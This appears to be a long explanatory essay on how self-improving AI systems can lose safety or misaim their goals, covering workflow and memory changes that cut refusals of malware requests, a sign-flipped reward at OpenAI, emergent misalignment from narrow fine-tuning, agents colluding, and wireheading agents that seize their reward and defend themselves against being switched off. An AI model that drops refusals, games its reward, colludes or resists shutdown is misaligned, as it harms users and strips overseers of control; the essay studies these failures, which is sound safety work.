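Their workflow experiment comes closest to testing the filter. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, without changing the language model. The search started with a workflow that had a single step, writing an answer, and ran for 20 rounds on a set of programming problems. They kept the workflow with the best programming score, then gave the first workflow and this one 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The first workflow refused 36.3% of the requests, and the best-scoring one refused 5.6%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4%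 to 83.1%.

The winning workflow asked the model for three answers and then selected from them, and nothing in it looked dangerous. But the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless simulation. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selector always took a compliant answer when there was one, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the measured 5.6%, though the match may be partly luck, since the researchers used a setting at which repeated answers vary little.

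The other experiments also found losses, and Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each:

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, smaller base model) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

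In Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks, solves them and trains on the results. A computer checks the solutions by running them, so the training rewards correct code and involves no harmful material. All four models that Shao and colleagues tested still became less safe. The measured damage depended on the test. On HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, one model trained for programming fell from 70.5% to 63.5% safe responses. A busy engineer might overlook that drop, but the same model's refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

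SE-Agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, without altering its weights. With those notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer malicious requests. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%. Another quarter of its responses counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. It's unclear how much of this came from what the agent had learned, because long, unrelated programming advice might also make a model less likely to refuse.

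SEAgent (a different system, despite the name), an agent trained to operate a computer, practised on tasks it chose from its own recent failures. Before this practice, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it went ahead. The share of risky tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs.

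Shao and colleagues also tested seven models on 40 invented work situations, with and without a record of past actions and customer feedback. With the record, the models took actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, while no model did so without it. In one case, a medical assistant whose past reassurances had earned good feedback told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the result shows that a misleading memory can cause such actions, but not how often agents acquire one.

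One agent also built up its own history in a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60 and then got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Because it was learning from ratings, the refund counted as a success, and the agent came to associate refunds with good ratings.

In the tool experiments, agents built on eight models wrote a tool for one task and reused it for a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. The experiments had no before-and-after comparison. Many of the tools did what the first task required and became a problem only in the second, so an ordinary test would not catch the fault.

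This evidence supports the filter argument fairly well, but most of it concerns restraint errors, since a model that writes malware on request hasn't acquired a goal of spreading malware. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and some of them complied with most harmful requests even before they changed. The AFlow comparison covers only the first workflow and the winner, so we don't know whether the candidates that scored badly at programming were any safer.

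The remedies recovered only part of the lost safety. Extra safety training recovered about 70% of the loss in the weights experiment. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references recovered 28% of its lost refusals, and telling AFlow's selecting step to pay attention to safety recovered 24%. These were quick repairs applied afterwards. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before a change goes live, as the 90% test in the model does, but they didn't try this in these experiments.

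### When mistakes pay and when they don't

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn only from a record of past results in their prompt. In the first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems with a programming tool or by reasoning alone. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units from its reward, and reasoning alone subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool therefore made up for its larger deduction if it raised the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or by about 42 on an easy one.

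The agents practised on easy problems for up to five rounds and then took a test of hard ones. They learned that easy problems don't need the tool, but then stopped using it on hard problems too. One model trained to use the tool went from using it 57.3% of the time to 17.2%, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. A version without this training started less accurate but ended more accurate, falling only from 54.8% to 50.3%. Performance on easy problems hardly changed. Scores moved up and down between rounds, so the general decline matters more than the individual figures.

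Han and colleagues describe this as drift towards self-interested behaviour, but the agent didn't benefit. By their figures, the trained model's average payoff on hard problems fell from about 2.5 units to 2.0. It had learned the wrong lesson, which is best described as an ability error. This is an exception to the simple version of the filter argument, in which ability errors get caught, because tests limited to easy problems, the kind the agent had been practising, would have shown nothing wrong.

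Their second experiment shows that much depends on whether a violation is profitable. Eight agents decided simultaneously whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The agents then saw what everyone had done and played again, for three rounds in total.

The researchers had trained some of the models not to collude. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the more effective of two training methods cut it from 76.8% to 35.7% at first. But when two or four agents were enough, early successes encouraged others to join, and collusion increased over the rounds. In one game, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When six or eight agents were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

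This is encouraging for designers who can penalize violations. Training also sometimes held up without penalties. In a third experiment, agents bargained over a number that some were supposed to push up and others down. Models without special training increasingly abandoned their assigned side over six rounds, while a model trained to stick to its role rarely did. Han and colleagues conclude that current training gives limited protection, which fits the first two experiments better than the third.

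### Slow decline and how to detect it

Safety declined gradually in the Absolute-Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, whereas the customer-service agent went wrong after a single event. A test after each change should catch a sudden collapse but can easily miss a slow decline.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per generation, too little for a check on any one generation to detect. After 50 generations it has lost 40%. As they acknowledge, this is a calculation (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605), not a measurement. No experiment described here found a steady 1% loss, and SE-Agent lost 45 percentage points in three rounds. The example is still useful for designing tests, because a check that tolerates a 2% drop will never raise an alarm if it compares each version with the one before, but will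 raise one in the third generation if it compares each version with the original.

The comparison also has to use the same yardstick. Gong and colleagues define the change in risk from one version to the next as

Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J\*, E\*) − r(Sₜ; J\*, E\*),

where r is the measured risk, Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ are the old and new versions, J\* is a fixed judge and E\* a fixed test environment. If the judge changes between versions, a stricter judge can look like a more dangerous system, and a more lenient one can hide a real decline.

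Even a clean difference doesn't prove that the latest change caused it. Gong and colleagues warn that a newly discovered failure may have been present in earlier versions that nobody tested for it, and that more incidents may only mean the system had more opportunities to fail. They recommend keeping old versions so researchers can run the new test on them. They also note that a system that keeps choosing tasks it already does well may leave its weaknesses untested, much as the easy mathematics problems did.

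Few studies measure everything needed to test the filter argument. Pu and colleagues found that researchers studying systems that revise and reuse their own methods of improvement pay more attention to gains in ability than to whether the systems still respect their constraints and people can still intervene. A direct test would run safety checks on the rejected versions as well as the accepted ones. If damage to ability and damage to aims usually occur together, the rejected versions should be more dangerous to trust with a task. If the filter argument is right, the accepted versions should be more capable than the rejected ones but no safer.

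## Errors that change what the system aims at

The clearest recorded case of an AI learning the opposite of its intended goal is an accident at OpenAI in 2019. People caused it, so it wasn't a self-inflicted error. But it came from a small mistake in training code, and AI systems now write a lot of that kind of code.

### The reversed reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues taught GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a happy tone. Paid labellers compared four continuations at a time and picked the happiest. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a text, and then trained GPT-2 to produce text that this model rated highly.

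Ratings alone are a poor guide, because a language model can find strings of words that score well and that no person would ever write. In one test without a safeguard against this, GPT-2 produced phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly". The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is its predicted rating. π is the probability that the model in training writes y, and ρ is the probability that the original model does. If training has made y more likely, the logarithm is positive and the model loses reward in proportion to β, a constant.

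While reorganising its code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward R and also the sign of the penalty inside it. The two flips cancelled for the penalty, so GPT-2 maximised −r − β log(π/ρ). It still lost reward for leaving ordinary English, but it now gained reward for text that people would rate badly. If the bug had flipped only the sign of R, GPT-2 would have maximised −R, which is −r + β log(π/ρ). That would also have rewarded text the original model would almost never write, so the output would have been gibberish.

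| Sign of the rating | Sign of the language term | What training produces |
|---|---|---|
| + | − | Fluent, happy text (the intention) |
| − | + | Gibberish |
| + | + | Probably gibberish |
| − | − | Fluent text with the worst possible ratings (the accident) |

Ideally, the intended training produces a model that writes y with probability proportional to ρ(y|x)·e^(r/β), where ρ is the original model's probability and r is the rating. The bug changes this to ρ(y|x)·e^(−r/β). Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two continuations with ratings of +1 and −1, and β is 0.5. The intended training makes the better one about 55 times (e⁴) as likely as the worse one, while the reversed training makes the worse one more likely by the same factor. In both cases, ρ keeps the model close to ordinary English.

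The labelling instructions determined what counted as the worst output. Labellers had to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative even if it was cheerful, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when it started from an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "maximally bad output" and suggests giving every labeller a way to stop the training, like the Andon cord that lets Toyota workers halt an assembly line.

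This accident partly supports the comforting view of self-inflicted errors. Of the three ways to get the signs wrong, two ruin the text and one, flipping both, leaves a capable system with the wrong aim. If each sign had an independent 1% chance of flipping, exactly one would flip about 2% of the time, and both would flip 0.01% of the time. But a single bug flipped both, so multiplying the probabilities would have been badly misleading. Unlike the two bugs in the 2018 forum debate, which cancelled out, these two flips left the model fluent and reversed its aim.

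The penalty kept GPT-2 fluent regardless of what the rest of the objective rewarded. Similarly, most engineering that protects an AI's ability works just as well when the system is aimed at the wrong goal.

### Would anyone notice in time?

One could reply that people would notice a model like this and switch it off. OpenAI's staff did notice, and they lost little more than a training run.

Participants in an online forum later argued about whether the same bug could lead a much more capable AI to pursue the worst outcome imaginable. One of them estimated a chance of under one in a million that such an AI would kill everyone before people noticed a problem. The estimate assumed a system that knows nothing when training on the reversed objective begins. Such a system would most likely fail to learn at all, as had happened many times when this participant made the same mistake. It also couldn't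 hide the fault early on, because deception takes time to learn.

The same participant thought a sign error could be dangerous if developers instead took an already very capable system and inserted a goal as code, which the system then interpreted literally. But the participant seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way, and added that if they did, the difficulty of writing down the right goal would be the bigger worry.

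Others were less reassured. The person who had raised the question first estimated roughly 1 in 3,000, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000. Another thought that even a one-in-a-million chance deserved attention, because the bug had already happened once at a major AI company and extra care in future might reduce the odds only tenfold. These estimates are guesses, and the most confident participant avoided going lower mainly because they distrusted very small probabilities.

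GPT-2 fits neither design in that argument. It had learned English before anybody gave it a reward, so it wasn't a blank slate, and this is why the reversed training worked so well. Nobody inserted a literal description of the goal either. Developers still usually train language models on a large amount of text before using rewards, so we can learn little about them from the estimate for a blank slate.

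The effect also depends on which sign flips. One participant compared an AI to a web page that sorts comments by score. Reversing the sort order puts the worst comments first. Counting upvotes against a comment instead fills the top places with comments nobody has voted on, which is useless but not the worst result. Similarly, some AI systems earn a bonus for trying new strategies, and a system penalized for this would probably just get stuck. So most sign errors in an AI probably wouldn't reverse its goal.

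A complete reversal is also about the easiest goal error to spot, provided somebody is checking. In a separate thread, a more pessimistic participant replied that careful organisations have tests and still suffer disasters, because occasionally every safeguard fails at once. Expensive hardware also gives companies a reason to keep training overnight, when staff may not be watching. Self-improvement adds a further problem, because if the system evaluates its new version using the reversed reward, it will give that version a high score.

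### Keeping away from fates worse than death

Reversing a goal is most dangerous when the original goal closely matches what people want. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) bases a design principle on this. It calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose an AI's utility function, V, captures human values exactly. Maximising V would produce the best possible future and maximising −V the worst, yet the two programs differ by a minus sign. By contrast, flipping the sign of a goal that is only about paperclips produces an AI that gets rid of paperclips.

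V is also dangerous if somebody tries to extort the AI, because the most effective threat is whatever V ranks lowest.

One apparent solution to a flipped sign in an AI's goal is to add a decoy. The designers give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W makes one pointless event the worst possible outcome, such as a particular meaningless code appearing on a piece of paper. If a cosmic ray then flips the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper with that code on them, which kills everyone but spares them a fate worse than death.

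Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't work, because the AI would remove the decoy, W. Nobody would write that code on paper by chance. It is a risk only because W singles it out, which gives extortionists something to threaten and a reversed AI something to maximise. The AI's next version would therefore do better by the standard of U without W, even though removing W brings back the original danger. U ranks the pieces of paper below the worst outcome under V, so the AI would rather risk that outcome.

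This is an exception to Omohundro's expectation that a careful AI will preserve its utility function. Here the AI changes the function because it is being careful, and by its own standard it hasn't made a mistake.

Yudkowsky also considers repairing the decoy by choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen occasionally anyway, so that W would no longer be its only cause. However, the penalty would have to be small enough that the AI didn't neglect everything else to prevent the event, and presumably large enough to distract a reversed AI.

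His preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out of the system's goal. An early advanced AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. People labelling its training examples would give the same label, "bad", to both death and fates worse than death. If the sign of such a goal flipped, nothing in it would single out torture.

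He doesn't think designers can stay as far from ordinary extinction as from fates worse than death, which are a much smaller target and so easier to keep well away from. In his view, anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that would destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. Designers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other.

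Language models make this advice harder to follow, because they learn from human writing and so already contain detailed information about what people dread. Designers can still limit what the reward distinguishes. OpenAI's labelling instructions instead singled out one kind of text as especially bad, and the reversed model ended up producing it. But OpenAI had a sensible reason to prefer a dull sentence to an obscene one. A reward that treats all bad outcomes alike gives an AI no reason to choose the milder of two harms when it can't avoid both.

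Another suggestion, which a forum participant credited to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, is to make the goal symmetrical. Let U be a score between 0 and 1, and let X be a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises XU, which is highest when X = 1 and U = 1. If an error flips the sign, the AI minimises XU instead, which is lowest when X = −1 and U = 1. The AI therefore aims for the same good world in both cases. This protects against a flip of the whole expression but not against an error inside U.

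### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

The essayist Brian Tomasik extends this worry to goals that are slightly wrong in other ways. On the website Reducing Suffering, he argues that an AI with almost the right values could cause far more suffering than one with completely alien values. An AI whose values concern minds but rest on a misunderstanding of them might create a great many minds, while an AI with the sole goal of making paperclips would have no particular reason to create any.

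One of Tomasik's examples is an AI that people ask to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of slightly abnormal brains that suffer from depression or anxiety. He expects much less suffering per mind than after a sign flip, because here the suffering is a side effect rather than the aim.

He also gives an example from 2016, when an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email warning that hackers had tried to get into Podesta's account. The warning was itself a trick by hackers. A staff member replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password, and later told reporters that he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either a correct reply or an unintelligible one would have protected the account.

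Tomasik claims that giving an AI a concern for suffering could backfire. If the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering that it could, an AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the reversed goal could create all the rest. On this calculation, the concern does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal exceeds one in a million. The threshold's match with the forum estimate means little, since both are round numbers that somebody chose and the forum estimate was about extinction. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and suspects that concern for suffering is positive, at least among people who might research these problems.

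The argument also implies that research on giving AI human values could first raise the risk of a near miss and then lower it. The risk is close to zero if nobody does this research, because the AI's values won't resemble human values at all, and zero if the research succeeds completely. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

Tomasik himself raises some good objections. An AI that mostly shares human values might at least avoid the worst forms of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser could run simulations full of suffering if they helped it make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness in a way that leads it to create fewer minds. He has no firm opinion on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall. Forum participants added that the worst case requires nearly everything to go right. The AI needs an accurate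 account of human values and enough competence to act on it, with a failure in exactly the wrong place.

Still, the argument is relevant to self-modification because a self-improving AI starts with the goals it has and changes them a little at a time, rather than picking at random from all possible goals. If the developers did their job well, its first goal errors will all be near misses. Most of those will probably be mild, and an AI that still roughly shares human values may also be more willing to let people correct it.

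### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

The GPT-2 bug was easy to diagnose because the reward was a formula with a sign in it. But most of what a language model has learned about how to behave is stored in its weights, where training for one purpose can change other things too. Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning (briefly training further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity. A version fine-tuned on secure code didn't do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

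Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the commonly cited rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The most useful follow-up for judging self-inflicted errors is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, because they measured ability as well as behaviour. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 narrow datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested all 104 results for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out any test item from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

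Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. Zero means no change, and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. If a model misbehaved on 20% of items to begin with, a Δ of 0.306 would bring it to about 44%.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
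| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The ability column averages scores on three standard tests, which cover science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original score, but four of those six still behaved considerably worse. So training can badly damage a model's conduct while barely reducing its measured ability.

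However, the last column shows that the six models whose behaviour changed most also gave many more confused or rambling answers, which a person using them would notice. This gives some support to the idea that damage to aims and damage to ability go together. But the ability tests mostly did not detect this loss of coherence. Qwen3-8B's score rose by a point while its share of coherent answers fell by 26, so a developer who relied on those three tests would have accepted the new version.

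Betley's eight questions, the usual test for emergent misalignment, can also miss the damage. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on them on average, even though discrimination had increased by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other language models to grade the answers, so small differences in the table may be noise. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may also be near zero because the fine-tuning method reached only part of the model's unusual design.

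### How robust is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found large changes in much smaller models and no clear relationship with size. Part of the difference probably comes from the training data, since Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained narrowly on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time.

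Some of the effect may have little to do with the training data being harmful. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless preferences, some of them scatological, and got misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, compared with the 4% an earlier study had reported for deliberately bad code. Fine-tuning on unusual data may therefore normally produce a few per cent of misaligned answers. This is a reason to doubt the low rates in this literature, but it offers little reassurance about a system that frequently retrains itself.

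The experiments also conflict on why the behaviour spreads. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces it to an internal feature that corresponds to a badly behaved "persona", which the training strengthens. Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that it is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found that answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. If they are right, developers can predict where a change will do damage and test there first.

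The most practical good news is Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that their models learned to write insecure code well before the rest of their behaviour changed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 with no significant harm to its other behaviour, which deteriorated sharply soon afterwards. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance. But a self-improving system that trains until its score stops rising would train past the safe stopping point.

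### Could a system do this to itself?

In these experiments people chose the training data, often because it was bad. Shao and colleagues contrast this with their own work, in which agents became less safe even though nobody gave them insecure examples. But a self-improving system also needs training data, which it often writes itself, and it could choose data that is narrow and slightly wrong without anyone intending it to.

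Reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a trick, is the most likely source of errors that change what a system aims at. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which training on reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, even when the tasks were harmless. A system that trains on its own highest-scoring work will train on some tricks unless something filters them out. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, lists emergent misalignment among the ways self-improvement by training can fail.

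Whether this is a goal error is debatable. A model that gives a murderous answer to one question in five, and sensible answers to the rest, isn't working steadily towards anything. Its behaviour looks at least as much like a consistency error. Researchers have mostly tested answers to questions, which are weaker evidence of what a model would pursue over a long task. The experiments do show, more narrowly, that a small change made for one purpose can alter conduct in areas nobody was trying to change.

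Further training can sometimes undo the damage too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to restore a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behaviour. A self-improving system might therefore repair a goal error by accident, but its next round of training could bring the error back.

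### When a goal error makes a system safer

A goal error reduces danger if the old goal was harmful and the new one gives the system little reason to act. This happened by chance with the AI that lost its goal of keeping customers by any means.

For such an error to make the system safer, the new goal has to be idle, meaning that the system can satisfy it with little effort and then has no reason to do more. Answering the question in front of it is one such goal. Making paperclips is not idle, even though it sounds harmless, because there is always another paperclip to make, so a capable system with that goal has a use for every resource it can get. A system that finds a way to reward itself could have reasons to protect its supply of reward, so it may not be idle even if it looks that way.

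How often goal errors help depends on how many systems had harmful goals to begin with. Suppose 5% do. Suppose also that a goal error turns a harmful goal into a harmless one half the time, and a harmless goal into a harmful one 10% of the time. After one goal error in each system, the share with harmful goals is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12%.

The errors have more than doubled the risk, even though a harmful goal was five times as likely to become harmless as a harmless goal was to become harmful. With these invented numbers, goal errors reduce the risk only if more than about 17% of systems start out harmful. If the errors continue, the share of harmful systems settles at about 17% (0.1/0.6), wherever it started.

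Testing makes this worse, because a system with an idle goal scores badly. If developers undo nine in ten of the changes that would have made a harmful system idle, but catch none of the changes that make an idle system harmful, the share of harmful systems eventually rises to 67% (0.1/0.15). Tests that look for harmful aims would lower that share.

By Omohundro's reasoning, a capable system with an ambitious harmful goal will try to prevent errors that would replace that goal. A system whose goal is to answer the current question has much less reason to protect its goal, so a mistake can more easily leave it with a worse one.

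## Errors in how the system measures its own success

A self-improving system needs a measure of success, such as a reward, a benchmark score or a set of tests, to decide which of its changes to keep. If it can also edit that measure, it can ruin the measure by setting it to its maximum, so that everything the system does counts as perfect, or by ending up with tests that pass whatever it has already changed. Theorists have written mostly about maximised rewards, but biased tests are more mundane and occur in ordinary coding agents.

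### Wireheading and the Simpleton Gambit

Wireheading occurs when a system takes control of its own reward and increases it. The term alludes to experiments from the 1950s in which rats could stimulate their own reward circuitry. Omohundro expected nearly all capable systems to guard against this, since raising the measure of success doesn't achieve what it was meant to track. Yampolskiy was less confident, concluding in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

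In "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents" (*Artificial General Intelligence*, 2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring use a thought experiment they call the Simpleton Gambit to ask whether agents that can rewrite their own code would harm themselves. A Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you perfectly happy, all-knowing or immortal, whichever you choose. The operation will also leave you as intelligent as a stone, and there is a small chance that it goes wrong.

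Their agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Each agent puts a value on the history h of everything it has done and observed:

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|)·u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here u(h) is the agent's utility, a number from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the agent gives at time t to utility that arrives at time |h|. The last term is the value of the agent's best next action a, averaged over what might happen afterwards. The agents differ in whether they get utility from receiving reward, reaching a goal, predicting correctly or gaining knowledge.

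A utility-maximising agent values intelligence only for the utility it brings. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry points out, such an agent will therefore accept a genuine offer to trade its intelligence for more utility than it could get any other way. If it has misjudged the offer, though, it can end up much worse off. Suppose a reward-seeker averages a reward of 0.6 per step, and the operation that removes its intelligence will give it 1 per step if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Accepting is the better bet if the agent puts the chance of success above 60%.

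*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, defines a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. This agent would have to refuse to be turned into a stone, whatever it was offered in return, because the change would alter its code and nothing that happened afterwards could count as a gain.

The answer also depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future, since the operation may change that function. Heinisch found in *Universal agents and utility functions* that an agent always accepts the operation if it judges everything by the function it will have at the end. Another agent adds up the utility it will experience at each step, using the function it has at that step. It accepts if the later bliss outweighs what it gives up by its present function, which depends heavily on how many steps remain.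 A commenter suggested an agent that judges every future by its current function, while expecting its later self to follow a different one. This agent declines the operation because becoming a contented stone would not advance its current goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) similarly concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. A careless self-improver may well judge its changes by its current utility function, but almost by definition it doesn't foresee their effects.

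### The delusion box

An agent that accepts the gambit is harmless, since a stone can't do anything. But it loses its intelligence only because Orseau and Ring made that part of the offer. Their companion paper gives the agent a "delusion box" instead, a device between the world and its senses that it can program to alter what it observes. Using the box costs it no intelligence. Ring and Orseau offer arguments, rather than full proofs, about what each type of agent would do:

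| Agent | How it would use the box | What it would then see |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Sets its reward to 1 | The real world, apart from the reward |
| Goal-seeker | Fakes the observations that count as reaching its goal | Its own fakes |
| Prediction-seeker | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict | Its own sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Doesn't use it consistently | The real world |

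The reward-seeker doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the reward it expects to get honestly. Its expected reward is more than P if it tries the box and less than P·r̄ + (1 − P) if it ignores it, even if it would get the maximum reward of 1 in a world without the box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, that threshold is 67%.

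The knowledge-seeker is the exception because it can't learn anything from observations it made up. Orseau explained in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that rewards, unlike knowledge, are easy to fake. He conceded that the 2011 version could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, but said a newer version did not have this defect. Resisting delusion doesn't make an agent safe, though, because an agent that seeks only knowledge could do a lot of damage through its experiments.

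In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed another solution, defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows its observations are fake then gains nothing from them. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replied that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That reply is fair for an agent that stays as its designers built it, but a self-improver could damage its model in a later edit and then measure its success wrongly, even with its utility function intact.

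### Is a wireheaded system harmless?

According to one argument, an agent that rewrites its utility function so that every outcome scores 1 is harmless. An agent acts to get reward, and if no action scores better than any other, it has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If it learns from reward, a constant reward also leaves it with nothing to learn. On this argument, the error harms only the developers, who lose a working agent.

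This is right about an agent that has edited the function it plans with, but wrong about one that has only seized the reward signal and still plans to receive as much of it as possible. Ring and Orseau compare the second agent to a human drug user, except that it can still reason and observe the world. They then suppose that the environment can alter the agent's code, which means the agent can die. In a simplified case, the code either stays as it is or turns into a simpleton's, and the box pays the full reward for as long as the original code survives. The reward-seeker then has the same utility as the survival agent, so both behave the same way.

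The goal-seeker and prediction-seeker are less able to defend themselves, because the fake observations that satisfy them also keep them from seeing threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

An agent could reach this point even if its designers meant the reward to stand for something else. Suppose they send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied the designers. No observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has a reason to take over sending the reward.

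An article on The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an agent whose reward is a number that it sees through a camera. The agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1, because some risk to the camera always remains, such as an asteroid or meddling humans, and more energy can always reduce that risk. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The article assumes that the agent could gain that much power and would beat people in a direct contest.

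A wireheaded agent gains more from defending itself the further ahead it plans. Suppose it receives 1 unit of reward per step and has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of being switched off permanently. If it plans one step ahead, removing the risk gains it a millionth of a unit. If it plans a million steps ahead, it expects about 632,000 units instead of a million, so removing the risk gains it about 368,000. The short-sighted agent won't defend itself if doing so means giving up even a little reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness, imitating people and several other remedies, but they have concerns about all of them.

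It also matters whether the agent can secure its reward all at once. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker can reach its goal only once, and the value of success halves with every step of delay. Spending ten steps on building defences would cut that value to about a thousandth. If the goal-seeker can fake success immediately, it should do so, and afterwards it has nothing left to gain. The reward-seeker receives reward at every step, so it always has more to protect.

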